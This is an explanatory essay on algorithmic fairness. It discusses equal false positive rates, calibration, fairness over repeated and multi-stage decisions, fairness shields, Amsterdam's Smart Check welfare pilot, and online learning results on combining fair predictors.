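The best reply is to change what counts as a mistake. Three people in room A are false positives only because their coins, which favoured heads, landed tails after the prediction. A defender of equalised odds can instead define the innocent as people whose real chance of the outcome was below the threshold at the time of the decision. The predictor then makes no mistakes, and its FPR is zero in both rooms. This definition answers Hedden's example, but it makes the standard much harder to apply because nobody can observe a defendant's real chance of reoffending, and it differs from what ProPublica measured.

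The revision does not help with benefit claims, which are already correct or incorrect when the agency scores them. For cases like these, Hedden instead argues that if we sort any population into two rooms at random, the rooms' false positive rates may differ by chance, without the rule becoming unfair to the people in either room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a different statistical standard, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva defends. His "base rate tracking" requires differences in average scores between groups to match differences in their base rates. Hedden's predictor meets this standard, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Any score that is calibrated within groups meets it, so Eva's standard does not support requiring equal FPRs. It also implies that treating groups alike is unfair if their risks differ.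 *Algorithmic Fairness* objects that airports screen everyone's bags even though some travellers pose more risk than others, and that many people see this as a model of fairness.

Critics also object to calibration. According to the encyclopedia, Lily Hu points out that a score calibrated by race and by sex will still be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it predicts perfectly.

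### A gap as a sign of unfairness

Hellman agrees that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but she thinks they matter more than calibration does. A calibrated score helps people decide what to believe, but fairness usually concerns what they do, and that also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment.

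Hellman therefore uses the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate to examine how a rule trades one kind of mistake for the other. If juries convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, they would be weighing wrongful convictions differently by race. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. These ratios make it look as if COMPAS was designed to treat a wrongful flag as less serious when the defendant is Black.

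Hellman concedes that a court that weighs errors identically for two groups will still get different ratios of false positives to false negatives if it has stronger evidence of risk about one group. Hedden's rooms, for example, have ratios of 3 and 1. She treats a difference in ratios as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether they reflect an earlier injustice. Equal ratios also don't guarantee equal FPRs, since one group could have twice the FPR and twice the false negative rate of another and still have the same ratio.

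Castro similarly calls equal FPRs a useful heuristic for finding unfairness, and Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that it is a mistake to treat such criteria as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. Long and Hedden also accept that a gap in FPRs can be evidence of unfairness. The gap is weak evidence by itself, because base rates often differ between groups, and when they do, even perfectly careful rules often produce a gap.

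### Two causes of a gap

The table compares the benefits example with two cases in which the agency's test works worse for one group. Each group submits 1,000 claims.

| Cause of the gap | Base rates | FPRs | TPRs | PPVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates (groups A and B) | 50%, 20% | 15%, 3.75% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 80% |
| Misleading test (groups D and E) | 20%, 20% | 3.75%, 15% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 50% |
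| Uninformative test (groups F and G) | 50%, 50% | 5%, 30% | 95%, 70% | 95%, 70% |

When the gap in false positive rates comes only from base rates, the agency applies the same threshold to calibrated scores for both groups. Someone from group A whose claim was correct can object that the check was needless, but not that the agency would have skipped it if the same file had come from group B. If the scores are based on relevant and accurate information, the rule itself does not seem unfair.

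The gap may still do harm. Long notes that each false positive may be worse in a community that already has many, and that outsiders may draw prejudiced conclusions from a high FPR. These harms could justify a higher threshold for group A. The right threshold depends on the size of these harms, so it need not make the FPRs equal.

In the second case, software misreads a type of payslip that is common in group E, so more of that group's correct claims score 0.8. A flag is right four times out of five in group D but only half the time in group E. This is clearly unfair, and checking calibration exposes it as well as comparing FPRs does. Long compares such an error to using a lower threshold for one group. The remedy may require treating the groups' scores differently. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes a job test that understates a minority's ability because the testing environment exposes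 them to stereotype threat, the pressure of possibly confirming a stereotype, so an employer who adjusts the minority's scores is correcting an error.

In the third, harder case, the agency has good records for group F, so half the claims score 0.95 and half score 0.05. Its records for group G are poor, so half the claims score 0.7 and half score 0.3. The agency checks claims that score above 0.6. Its scores are calibrated for both groups, yet people with correct claims are six times as likely to be checked in group G as in group F.

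In Hedden's rooms, which have the same structure, nobody could learn more about a coin than its label reveals, but the agency might be able to get better records. The encyclopedia describes a standard from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone that captures this difference. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available test, and says that such a claim does not compare groups. But an agency that pays for good records on only one group has treated the groups differently, so the comparison seems legitimate here.

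Equalising the FPRs would be a poor remedy. The agency could bring group G's FPR down to 5% by checking only a random sixth of the claims it now flags. That would spare 125 people a needless check, but it would miss about 290 more incorrect claims and would not improve the records. Equal FPRs can also hide the problem, as they did when the agency lost group A's files.

### When injustice causes the difference in base rates

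A rule can be accurate and still add to an earlier wrong. In Hellman's example, a parole board learns that victims of child abuse reoffend more often. If it keeps them in prison longer, it makes them suffer again for something others did to them, which she calls compounding injustice. The same could happen to a racial group if bad schools led many of its members to drop out and a risk score counted their lack of education against them.

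Lee-Stronach argues that relying on algorithms amid structural injustice is itself procedurally unjust, because algorithms cannot distinguish finely enough between cases that are relevantly alike and cases that are not, which he thinks takes human deliberation. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, instead separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of how society distributes benefits. Hedden likewise suggests that the best response may be to leave the predictor unchanged and reform criminal justice, pay reparations, or change how courts act on its predictions.

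An unjust cause strengthens the case for changing a decision, for instance by ignoring some evidence or imposing a lighter burden. But it does not show that the FPRs should be equal, because the people whom society has wronged may belong to the group with the lower base rate. If group B were the poorer group in the benefits example, the best rule with equal FPRs would impose 90 more needless checks on its members. Long thinks that COMPAS makes equal FPRs look more attractive than they are because the group with the higher FPR happens to be the disadvantaged one.

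Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that we can learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties. For example, two groups of claimants might face the same rate of needless checks but wait very different lengths of time for their money.

### Different standards for people at equal risk

Enforcing equal FPRs usually means that the risk level at which a person is flagged depends on their group. Castro imagines a court that wants the same FPR for men and women when it detains defendants. Since men are more often violent, the court has to jail some women at risk levels at which it releases men, so these women are jailed because of how men behave. The separate thresholds in the benefits example put people in group B whose claims are correct in the same position. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* describes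 a related conflict between adjusting group error rates and treating similar individuals alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike can support both sides. Two claimants may be alike in their risk scores, or alike in having filed correct claims. The agency can act only on the first similarity because it sees only the scores. Someone from group B whom it checks at a score of 0.2 could object that it left a riskier claim from group A unchecked, and the agency could justify the difference only by citing the groups' averages.

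This objection is strong when mistakes are equally harmful to everyone. It is weaker when they aren't, and Long accepts that detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants. But that argument depends on the harm of detention, and it would apply even if the false positive rates were equal.

The objection applies to separate thresholds, not to better evidence or milder consequences, both of which Hellman also supports. A different argument for equal error rates is that they give everyone the same incentive to obey the rules, but this depends on how people respond to decisions.

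### Thresholds and disparate impact in law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes explicit racial classification, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Hellman concludes that different risk thresholds for Black and white people would be disparate treatment. She thinks a designer may lawfully use race to decide which other facts are relevant, for example if unstable housing predicts reoffending among white people but not Black people. Since 1991, federal law has explicitly banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

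Disparate impact alone does not violate the US Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a violation requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact can violate employment and housing statutes, unless the employer or landlord can justify the practice. Under a common employment guideline, a ratio below 80% between two groups' hiring rates is a warning sign. Comparing hiring rates is closer to demographic parity than to equal FPRs. Employers also take a risk if they change results to avoid a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results.

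On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules and remove them from their regulations. The federal employment commission then told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The order did not change the statutes or court precedents, so workers and tenants can still bring cases themselves.

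European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A gap in FPRs could help show such a disadvantage, but EU equality law does not require the rates to be equal. Separate thresholds by race or sex would normally count as direct discrimination, which has only narrow exceptions, including some forms of positive action. Accurate statistics may not justify them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums.

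## What equality can mean when decisions are repeated

Benefits agencies and courts make decisions for years and change their rules along the way. An agency might lower its threshold when it hires inspectors and raise it when they leave. A requirement of equal false positive rates (FPRs) could apply to each rule while it is in force or to all the agency's decisions so far, taken together.

| Standard | What must match across groups |
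|---|---|
| Per-round fairness | The FPR of the rule in force, in every round |
| Cumulative fairness | All false positives so far, divided by all negatives so far |
| Fairness in every window | The same ratio, counted separately over each month or each run of, say, 1,000 claims |
| Running fairness | The cumulative ratio at every moment after a starting period |
| Limit fairness | The value that the cumulative ratio approaches if decisions continue forever |
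| Fairness of the chain | The share of negatives who suffer the final penalty after all the stages of a process |

### Fair months that add up to an unfair total

Suppose the benefits agency checks more claims in one month than in the next, and that each month its rule has the same false positive rate in both groups.

| | A: correct claims | A: flagged | B: correct claims | B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
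| Month 1 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Month 2 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Both months | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

The agency meets the per-round standard exactly, yet over the two months people with correct claims were more than twice as likely to face a check in group A as in group B. A group's cumulative FPR is an average of its monthly rates, weighted by when its correct claims arrived. Group A submitted 80% of its correct claims in the month with more checks and group B submitted 20%, so the gap is

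(20% − 5%) × (80% − 20%) = 9 percentage points

The gap would disappear if the agency kept the same FPR in both months, or if both groups' correct claims were split between the months in the same proportions. If the two months alternated forever, the gap would settle at 9 points, so per-round fairness does not guarantee limit fairness either. Uneven arrival also causes problems for algorithms that learn by combining fair rules.

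It is not clear that anyone in group A has been wronged, because a person with a correct claim in month one faced the same risk in either group, and the agency may have had more inspectors that month. But an agency could schedule its heavy checking for the season when group A's members usually apply. That schedule would meet the per-round standard while violating the cumulative one.

The cumulative standard has the opposite weakness, because it lets an agency make up for one unfair month with another. If 500 correct claims arrive from each group in month three, the agency can bring both groups to a cumulative FPR of 13% by flagging 5% of these claims in group A and 23% in group B. The extra 90 people checked in group B did not benefit from the light checking in month two, because it spared other people, and the people in group A who were wrongly flagged earlier are not compensated.

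### Windows, running totals and limits

Per-round fairness depends on a rule's true error rates, while the cumulative standard depends on what actually happened to people. The two can differ by chance alone, especially when few claims have arrived.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) applies running fairness only after a "burn-in" period, because a single decision can change the observed FPR sharply when there are few cases. After four correct claims from each group, for instance, the observed FPRs can only be multiples of 25%, so any nonzero gap is at least 25 percentage points. The length of the burn-in is partly a value judgement, since the standard isn't enforced for people who apply during it.

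The cumulative FPR also changes less with each new decision as claims accumulate. Suppose the agency has handled 20,000 correct claims from each group, with an FPR of 15% for each. If it then flagged the next 200 correct claims from group A and none of the next 200 from group B, the cumulative gap would be only about one percentage point. A window covering just those claims would show rates of 100% and 0%. Windows are better at exposing recent unfairness, but the two-month example shows that equal rates in each window do not guarantee equal rates overall.

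Limit fairness is the weakest of these standards over any period that matters to a claimant. An agency could check everyone in group A and nobody in group B for ten years, then apply a fair rule to a steady flow of claims from then on, and still satisfy it. No finite record can prove a violation, because later decisions could always correct the average. Cano and colleagues treat the limit as the decision-maker's goal and pair it with a running standard that sets how much unfairness is tolerable in the meantime.

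### Two fair checks in a row

Many decisions pass through several stages. Suppose the agency penalises claimants only if two checks both flag their claims, and each check has an FPR of 20% in both groups. In group A, both checks misread the same type of payslip, so they wrongly flag the same people, and the agency penalises 20% of those with correct claims. In group B, the errors are independent, so the final rate is 20% × 20%, or 4%.

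The final FPR depends on how often the errors coincide as well as on how common they are:

P(both checks flag a correct claim) = f₁ × f₂ + ρ × σ₁ × σ₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the FPRs of the two checks, σ is the standard deviation √(f(1 − f)) of each check's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors among people with correct claims. When both FPRs are 20%, the final rate is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. The correlation is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so their final rates are 20% and 4%, a gap of 16 percentage points.

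If the agency instead penalised anyone whom either check flagged, the rates would be 20% in group A and 36% in group B, so the same checks with the same errors would now disadvantage group B. The average number of flags per correct claim is 0.4 in both groups under both policies. The inequality arises because the penalty depends on the combination of flags rather than their number.

When a penalty requires both checks to flag a claim, the final FPR is the first check's FPR multiplied by the second check's FPR among the correct claims that reach it. The final FPR is therefore equal across groups if both of these rates are. In this example, the second rate is 100% in group A and 20% in group B. An auditor can find this difference by testing the second check only on claims that the first has flagged, but will miss it if they test each check separately on all claims.

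### Fair lenders in competition

Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, studied the same effect among firms that make decisions in parallel. A borrower who would repay goes without a loan only if every lender refuses. Their standard is equal opportunity, which here means equal false positive rates, where a false positive is the refusal of a borrower who would repay.

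For two lenders that each meet this standard, the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers whom both refuse is σ₁ × σ₂ × the difference in correlation, as with the two checks. Gradwohl and colleagues imagine lenders that have their own data on one group but buy the same outside model for the other. If each lender wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers in both groups, both lenders refuse the same 20% in the group scored by the shared model. In the other group, both refuse only 4% of good borrowers, provided the lenders' own models make independent errors. The gap is largest, at 20 points, when the errors in that group never overlap, because every good borrower in it can then get a loan from at least one lender.

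A gap can also arise because members of one group have fewer lenders to choose from. Suppose that two lenders each reject 20% of the good borrowers who apply from either group, and that their errors are independent. Everyone in one group can apply to both lenders, but half of the other group can apply to only one. The share of good borrowers who get no loan is then 4% in the first group and 12% in the second.

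Making each lender fairer can therefore make the market less equal. In one of the paper's examples, each lender wrongly refuses 10% of one group and 20% of the other, but the errors overlap so that both lenders refuse 10% of each group. When each lender cuts the 20% rate to 10%, fewer people in the second group are refused by both, and the two groups are no longer equal. No good borrower is worse off, so it is hard to see the new inequality as a harm.

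Their other example is more worrying. One lender serves only one group and makes no mistakes. A second lender serves both groups and makes mistakes only about the group the first lender serves. If a fairness adjustment gives the second lender the same error rate in both groups, that lender will wrongly refuse people who have no other lender, and nobody will gain access to a loan.

Gradwohl and colleagues looked for the effect in about 890,000 Lending Club loans. The data had no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. In three experiments with two lenders competing for the same borrowers, adjusting each lender for fairness increased the combined gap in nearly 80% of runs when the models had 300 training examples, and in 16% to 30% of runs when they had 100,000.

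These percentages measure how often the gap grew, not by how much. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which few borrowers would notice. The experiments show that fairness by each lender does not guarantee fairness in the market, but they are not evidence of large harm.

### Overriding decisions to keep the record fair

A fairness shield is a program that monitors a sequence of decisions and can reverse one before it takes effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields that enforce fairness over a fixed number of decisions or at regular intervals while limiting the disruption from reversals. The thesis includes a counterexample in which one design, the static shield, fails to keep the sequence fair at every interval. The two-month example suggests why, since making each period fair by itself does not make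 the total fair.

Such shields tend to intervene only when a limit is about to be broken. Cano and colleagues describe a website that shows adverts from two companies and must keep company A's share between 40% and 60%. If A has had 40 of the first 100 slots and the website picks the other company next, A's share will fall below 40%, so a simple shield gives the slot to A. If the website favours one company, this keeps A's share within the range but close to its edge.

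Their own "energy shield" intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from a chosen point called the pivot. Suppose the website would pick A 65% of the time and the desired share is 50%:

1. While A's share is above the pivot, the shield reverses some of the choices of A and leaves the other company's slots alone.
2. A's share settles where the website's preference and the shield's corrections balance. For this to happen at 50%, the shield must reverse 23% of the choices of A at that point, because 65% × (1 − 0.23) is about 50%.
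3. In the long run it reverses 15% of all choices, which is the distance between 65% and 50%.
4. The pivot has to be below 50%, because the shield exerts no force at the pivot itself.

Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the desired value with probability 1. For any chosen margin, almost every possible history eventually stays within that margin of the target, but no date fixed in advance is late enough for all of these histories.

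For the short term, they prove an upper bound on the probability that the share is outside the tolerated range. The bound falls exponentially with the number of decisions and assumes that the website's own preference is already within the range. Even for a website that favours neither company, the bound drops below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The true risk is much lower, so they calculate it exactly for the early decisions and use the bound only for later ones. If the website's preference keeps changing in unknown ways, a strong enough shield can still keep the share within a range in the long run but can't steer it to a chosen value.

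For two groups of people, the theorems and experiments cover demographic parity but not equal FPRs. In the benefits example, a shield that equalised the share of claims flagged in each group would, in the long run, reverse about 18% of the flags in group A and 18% of the decisions not to flag in group B. Both groups would then have 31% of their claims checked. But because the shield ignores risk, it would lower group A's FPR from 15% to 12% and raise group B's from 3.75% to 21%.

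A shield for equal FPRs would need to keep a running count, which requires knowing which claims are correct. The agency learns whether a claim is correct only after checking it, and it may not check every claim.

Cano and colleagues tested energy shields on the COMPAS data and two financial datasets, in runs totalling 500 people. With the energy shield, the final gap in the share of people receiving the favourable decision averaged 2.6 percentage points, and it reversed about 25 decisions. Two earlier shields averaged gaps of 3.6 and 7.2 points, with about 24 and 6 reversals. The energy shield had a stricter long-term target, a gap of at most 7.5 points, while the others only had to stay within 15. The shield with the 7.2-point gap was therefore within its limit, and it reversed about a quarter as many decisions as the energy shield.

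### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to equalise wrongful investigations before putting its Smart Check model into use, and then measured the results. The model selected welfare applications for investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and the Pulitzer Center carries their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

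The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The negatives here are the applications that did not merit investigation, so

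false positive share = (1 − base rate) × FPR

The analysis gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. With those base rates, wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group would still leave the FPR about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The city's standard therefore allowed more wrongful flagging of non-Dutch people than equal FPRs would. The base rates are uncertain because, as the city admitted, its staff had to judge subjectively which past cases merited investigation.

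The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases that did not merit investigation.

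This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher FPR than other applicants, and that difference grew. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, nevertheless reported that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

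The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports used false positive shares to measure the nationality reversal, and a reversal in those shares doesn't necessarily mean that the FPRs reversed too. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited investigation.

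Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference between the sexes would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

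The threshold was probably too low, because cases that merited investigation were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised it but the reversal is harder to explain. A drop in base rates would not explain it. If both groups' base rates had fallen to the same low level and their FPRs had stayed constant, non-Dutch applicants would have had the higher false positive share, since equal shares in the earlier data implied a higher FPR for them. Either the model's error rates changed with the new applicants, or investigators judged the new cases differently, or the numbers were too small to be reliable.

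In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article reports that project manager Paul de Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city went back to having caseworkers select applications, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

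## Combining fair predictors when cases arrive in an uneven order

Amsterdam had two ways of choosing which applications to investigate, its caseworkers and its model, and the model's errors changed when new applicants arrived. An agency in this position might keep several predictors and rely more on whichever has made fewer mistakes so far. In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) studied predictors that each have the same false positive rate (FPR) in both groups when used alone. They proved that an algorithm combining such predictors often can't make about as few errors as the best one and also keep the cumulative FPRs equal across groups, because of the order in which cases may arrive.

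### Learning which predictor to follow

Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be people, models or simple rules, and the algorithm cannot change them. For each claim:

1. The algorithm picks a predictor at random, using probabilities that depend on the record so far, and does what that predictor recommends.
2. The agency finds out whether the claim was correct, and therefore which predictors were wrong.

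The second step is generous to the agency, since in practice it rarely learns the truth about claims it leaves unchecked.

Regret is the number of errors the algorithm makes, averaged over its random choices, minus the number the best single predictor would have made on the same claims. An algorithm has low regret if its regret per claim shrinks towards zero as claims accumulate. This has to hold for every possible sequence of claims, so theorists imagine an adversary who knows the algorithm and arranges the claims to make its regret as large as possible.

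The standard low-regret method is multiplicative weights. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm multiplies that weight by 1 − η each time the predictor makes an error, where the learning rate η is a small number. The algorithm follows each predictor with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. With two predictors and η = 0.1, the algorithm follows the worse one about 26% of the time if it has made 10 more errors than the other, and about 0.5% of the time if it has made 50 more.

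With d predictors, the method guarantees that

expected errors ≤ (1 + η) × errors of the best predictor + ln(d) / η

Suppose there are two predictors and 10,000 claims, and the better predictor makes 2,500 errors. With η = 0.0083, the algorithm makes at most about 104 more errors than that predictor. If the agency chooses η well, the bound on regret grows only with the square root of the number of claims.

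### How two fair predictors produce an unequal record

Blum and colleagues' first theorem concerns algorithms that ignore group membership. They proved it for false negative rates, but swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" gives the same result for FPRs. In that version, one predictor flags every claim, so its FPR is 100% in both groups. The other misjudges just over a quarter of claims in each group, among correct and incorrect claims alike, so its FPR is about 25% in both.

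The claims arrive in two phases of equal length. The table shows them for 8,000 claims.

| | A: correct | A: incorrect | B: correct | B: incorrect | Errors if always flagging | Errors of second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Just over 1,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | Just over 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Just over 2,000 |

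The groups are the same size and have the same base rate. Only the order differs: group B's incorrect claims all come first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In phase 1, always flagging is better by a tiny margin. If the algorithm relied much on the second predictor, the adversary could make every later claim incorrect. Always flagging would then make no further errors, and the algorithm could never make up the ground it had lost. A low-regret algorithm must therefore flag almost everyone in phase 1.
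2. In phase 2, always flagging errs on three-quarters of claims, so the algorithm must soon switch to the second predictor.
3. The algorithm has then flagged all 1,000 of group A's correct claims from phase 1 and about 250 from phase 2. That is 1,250 out of 2,000, an FPR of 62.5%, or 5/8.
4. Group B had no correct claims in phase 1. The algorithm flags about 500 of its 2,000 correct claims in phase 2, an FPR of 25%.

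The gap is 37.5 percentage points. The rates approach these figures as the number of claims grows and the second predictor's disadvantage in phase 1 shrinks. At any moment, people with correct claims faced the same risk of a check in both groups, so the gap arises as it did in the two-month example.

The second predictor alone would have made almost the same number of errors, with equal FPRs, but the agency could not have known this in phase 1.

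### Why knowing the group does not solve the problem

An algorithm that uses group membership could try to equalise the FPRs in phase 2, but this would needlessly burden another 750 people. Group A's FPR cannot fall below about 62.5% with these two predictors, because the algorithm has already flagged half of the group's correct claims. The algorithm would therefore have to raise group B's FPR by always flagging half of that group's claims in phase 2.

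Running multiplicative weights separately for each group doesn't equalise the FPRs either. For group A, the second predictor is better throughout, so the FPR is about 25%. For group B, always flagging makes no errors in phase 1 and ends it 500 errors ahead, then loses that lead over about 667 claims in phase 2. The algorithm flags all of these claims and a quarter of the remaining 1,333, so group B's FPR is about 50%. The gap is now 25 points in the other direction.

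Blum and colleagues' second theorem shows that no low-regret algorithm can avoid such gaps in general, even if it uses group membership. With the labels exchanged, one predictor flags everyone and the other flags nobody. Group A's share of the claims, b, must be below 49%. The adversary is also more powerful than before, because it sees how likely the algorithm is to flag a claim before choosing whether the claim is correct.

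Phase 1 covers about 1% of all claims. In this phase, all of group B's claims are incorrect, and a claim from group A is correct only if the algorithm has at least about a 99% chance of flagging it. In phase 2, all of group A's claims are incorrect and all of group B's are correct.

Group A's correct claims therefore arrive only when the algorithm is almost certain to flag them, which gives the group an FPR of about 99%. The algorithm can't avoid this by keeping its flagging probability lower, because it would then miss about 1% of a long run of incorrect claims. Always flagging would catch them all, and the adversary could make every later claim incorrect too.

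In group B, the FPR must be lower. Flagging nobody would be wrong only in phase 1 and on group A's claims in phase 2, which together make up less than about half of all claims. To keep its regret low, the algorithm can wrongly flag group B's claims in at most about half of the rounds of phase 2. Since group B supplies a share 1 − b of those claims, its FPR is at most about 0.5 / (1 − b). The gap is therefore at least about

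0.99 − 0.5 / (1 − b) = (0.49 − 0.99b) / (1 − b)

The minimum gap is 36.5 percentage points if group A makes up 20% of claims, and it falls to about 16 points at 40% and 1 point at 49%. An algorithm that learned separately for each group would soon stop flagging group B in phase 2, and its gap would be close to 98 points.

This theorem is weaker evidence about real agencies than the first. Few agencies face an adversary who reacts to the exact probability of a flag, although people who file more carefully when they expect a check would behave a little like group A in phase 1. The construction may also involve very few correct claims from group A, since the proof guarantees only that they make up about one in 10,000 of the group's claims. A large gap in the rates could therefore reflect harm to only a few people. Blum and colleagues note that the result cannot extend to groups of equal size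 with equally many positives and negatives. They leave open whether fairness is achievable in some of the cases in between.

### Equal overall error rates

The separate learners in the two-phase example did equalise overall error rates. Each made about 1,000 errors on its group's 4,000 claims, or about 25%. Blum and colleagues proved that if each predictor's overall error rate is the same in both groups, running multiplicative weights separately for each group keeps the algorithm's overall error rates nearly equal, regardless of the order in which claims and groups arrive.

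The proof relies on an unusual property of the method. Most analyses of learning algorithms show only that they do not perform much worse than the best predictor, but multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate also cannot perform much better:

(1 − 4η) × errors of the best predictor ≤ expected errors

The same predictor is best in both groups and has the same error rate in each. The algorithm's error rate in each group must be close to that rate, so its error rates in the two groups must be close to each other.

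With two predictors, the proof requires about 10,000 claims from each group to guarantee that the groups' error rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 250,000 from each to guarantee that they are within 1 point. If the predictors' own error rates differ slightly between groups, these limits grow by the same amount.

Both features of the method matter. Suppose first that the agency runs a single copy of multiplicative weights for everyone, with two predictors and four phases of equal length:

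| Phase | Group arriving | Predictor that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First |
| 2 | B | Second |
| 3 | A | Second |
| 4 | B | First |

Each predictor is wrong half the time in each group. But the algorithm comes to favor the first predictor on group A's claims, just before that predictor starts failing on group B's. By the end of phase 2 the predictors have made equally many errors, and the same thing happens in phases 3 and 4. The algorithm's error rate approaches zero for group A and 100% for group B.

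Suppose instead that the agency runs a separate copy of a more sophisticated algorithm for each group, one that can track changes in which predictor is best. In group A, an adversary can make the favoured predictor wrong every time, which keeps the algorithm's error rate at 50% or more. In group B, the best predictor changes only once, so the algorithm adapts and makes almost no errors. The predictors' error rates are the same in both groups, but the algorithm's error rates differ by almost 50 percentage points. The better algorithm produces more inequality only because it avoids errors in group B that multiplicative weights would have made, so it is hard to see why anyone in group A should prefer the worse one.

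Groups can have equal overall error rates but very different false positive rates, so Blum and colleagues recommend equalizing overall error rates only where all mistakes are similarly harmful, as in speech recognition.

### Giving up equality between groups

Blum and Lykouris later dropped the requirement of equality in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019). They argue that when everyone wants an accurate decision, as with a medical prescription, it would be wrong to treat one group worse merely to match another. Their algorithm aims to make nearly as few errors on each group as the best predictor available for that group.

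One algorithm uses "sleeping experts", predictors that make predictions only on some cases. It makes a copy of each predictor for each group, and each copy is active only when a member of its group arrives. For every group, regret then grows roughly with the square root of the group's size, even when the groups overlap and the cases arrive in an adversarial order.

This standard does not work for FPRs alone, because a rule that flags nobody has an FPR of zero and is trivially the best. Averaging the FPR and the false negative rate avoids that problem but creates another when groups overlap. In Blum and Lykouris's example, 20% of each group's members also belong to the other group. Everyone only in group A is positive, and everyone only in group B is negative. People in both groups are equally likely to be positive or negative, and nothing distinguishes the positives from the negatives. The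 average of the two error rates can be as low as 1/18 for either group, but achieving this requires flagging nobody in the overlap for group A and everybody there for group B. Even with all the data available in advance, any single rule leaves at least one group with an average of 1/4 or more.

*A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) gives a general test for whether a decision-maker can meet several long-run goals at once. In its setting, people's groups and features arrive at random, while an opponent controls the outcomes. The goals define a target region for running averages, such as regret and the difference in accuracy between groups. The decision-maker can steer the averages into this region if, for every fixed strategy of the opponent, some response would put them there.

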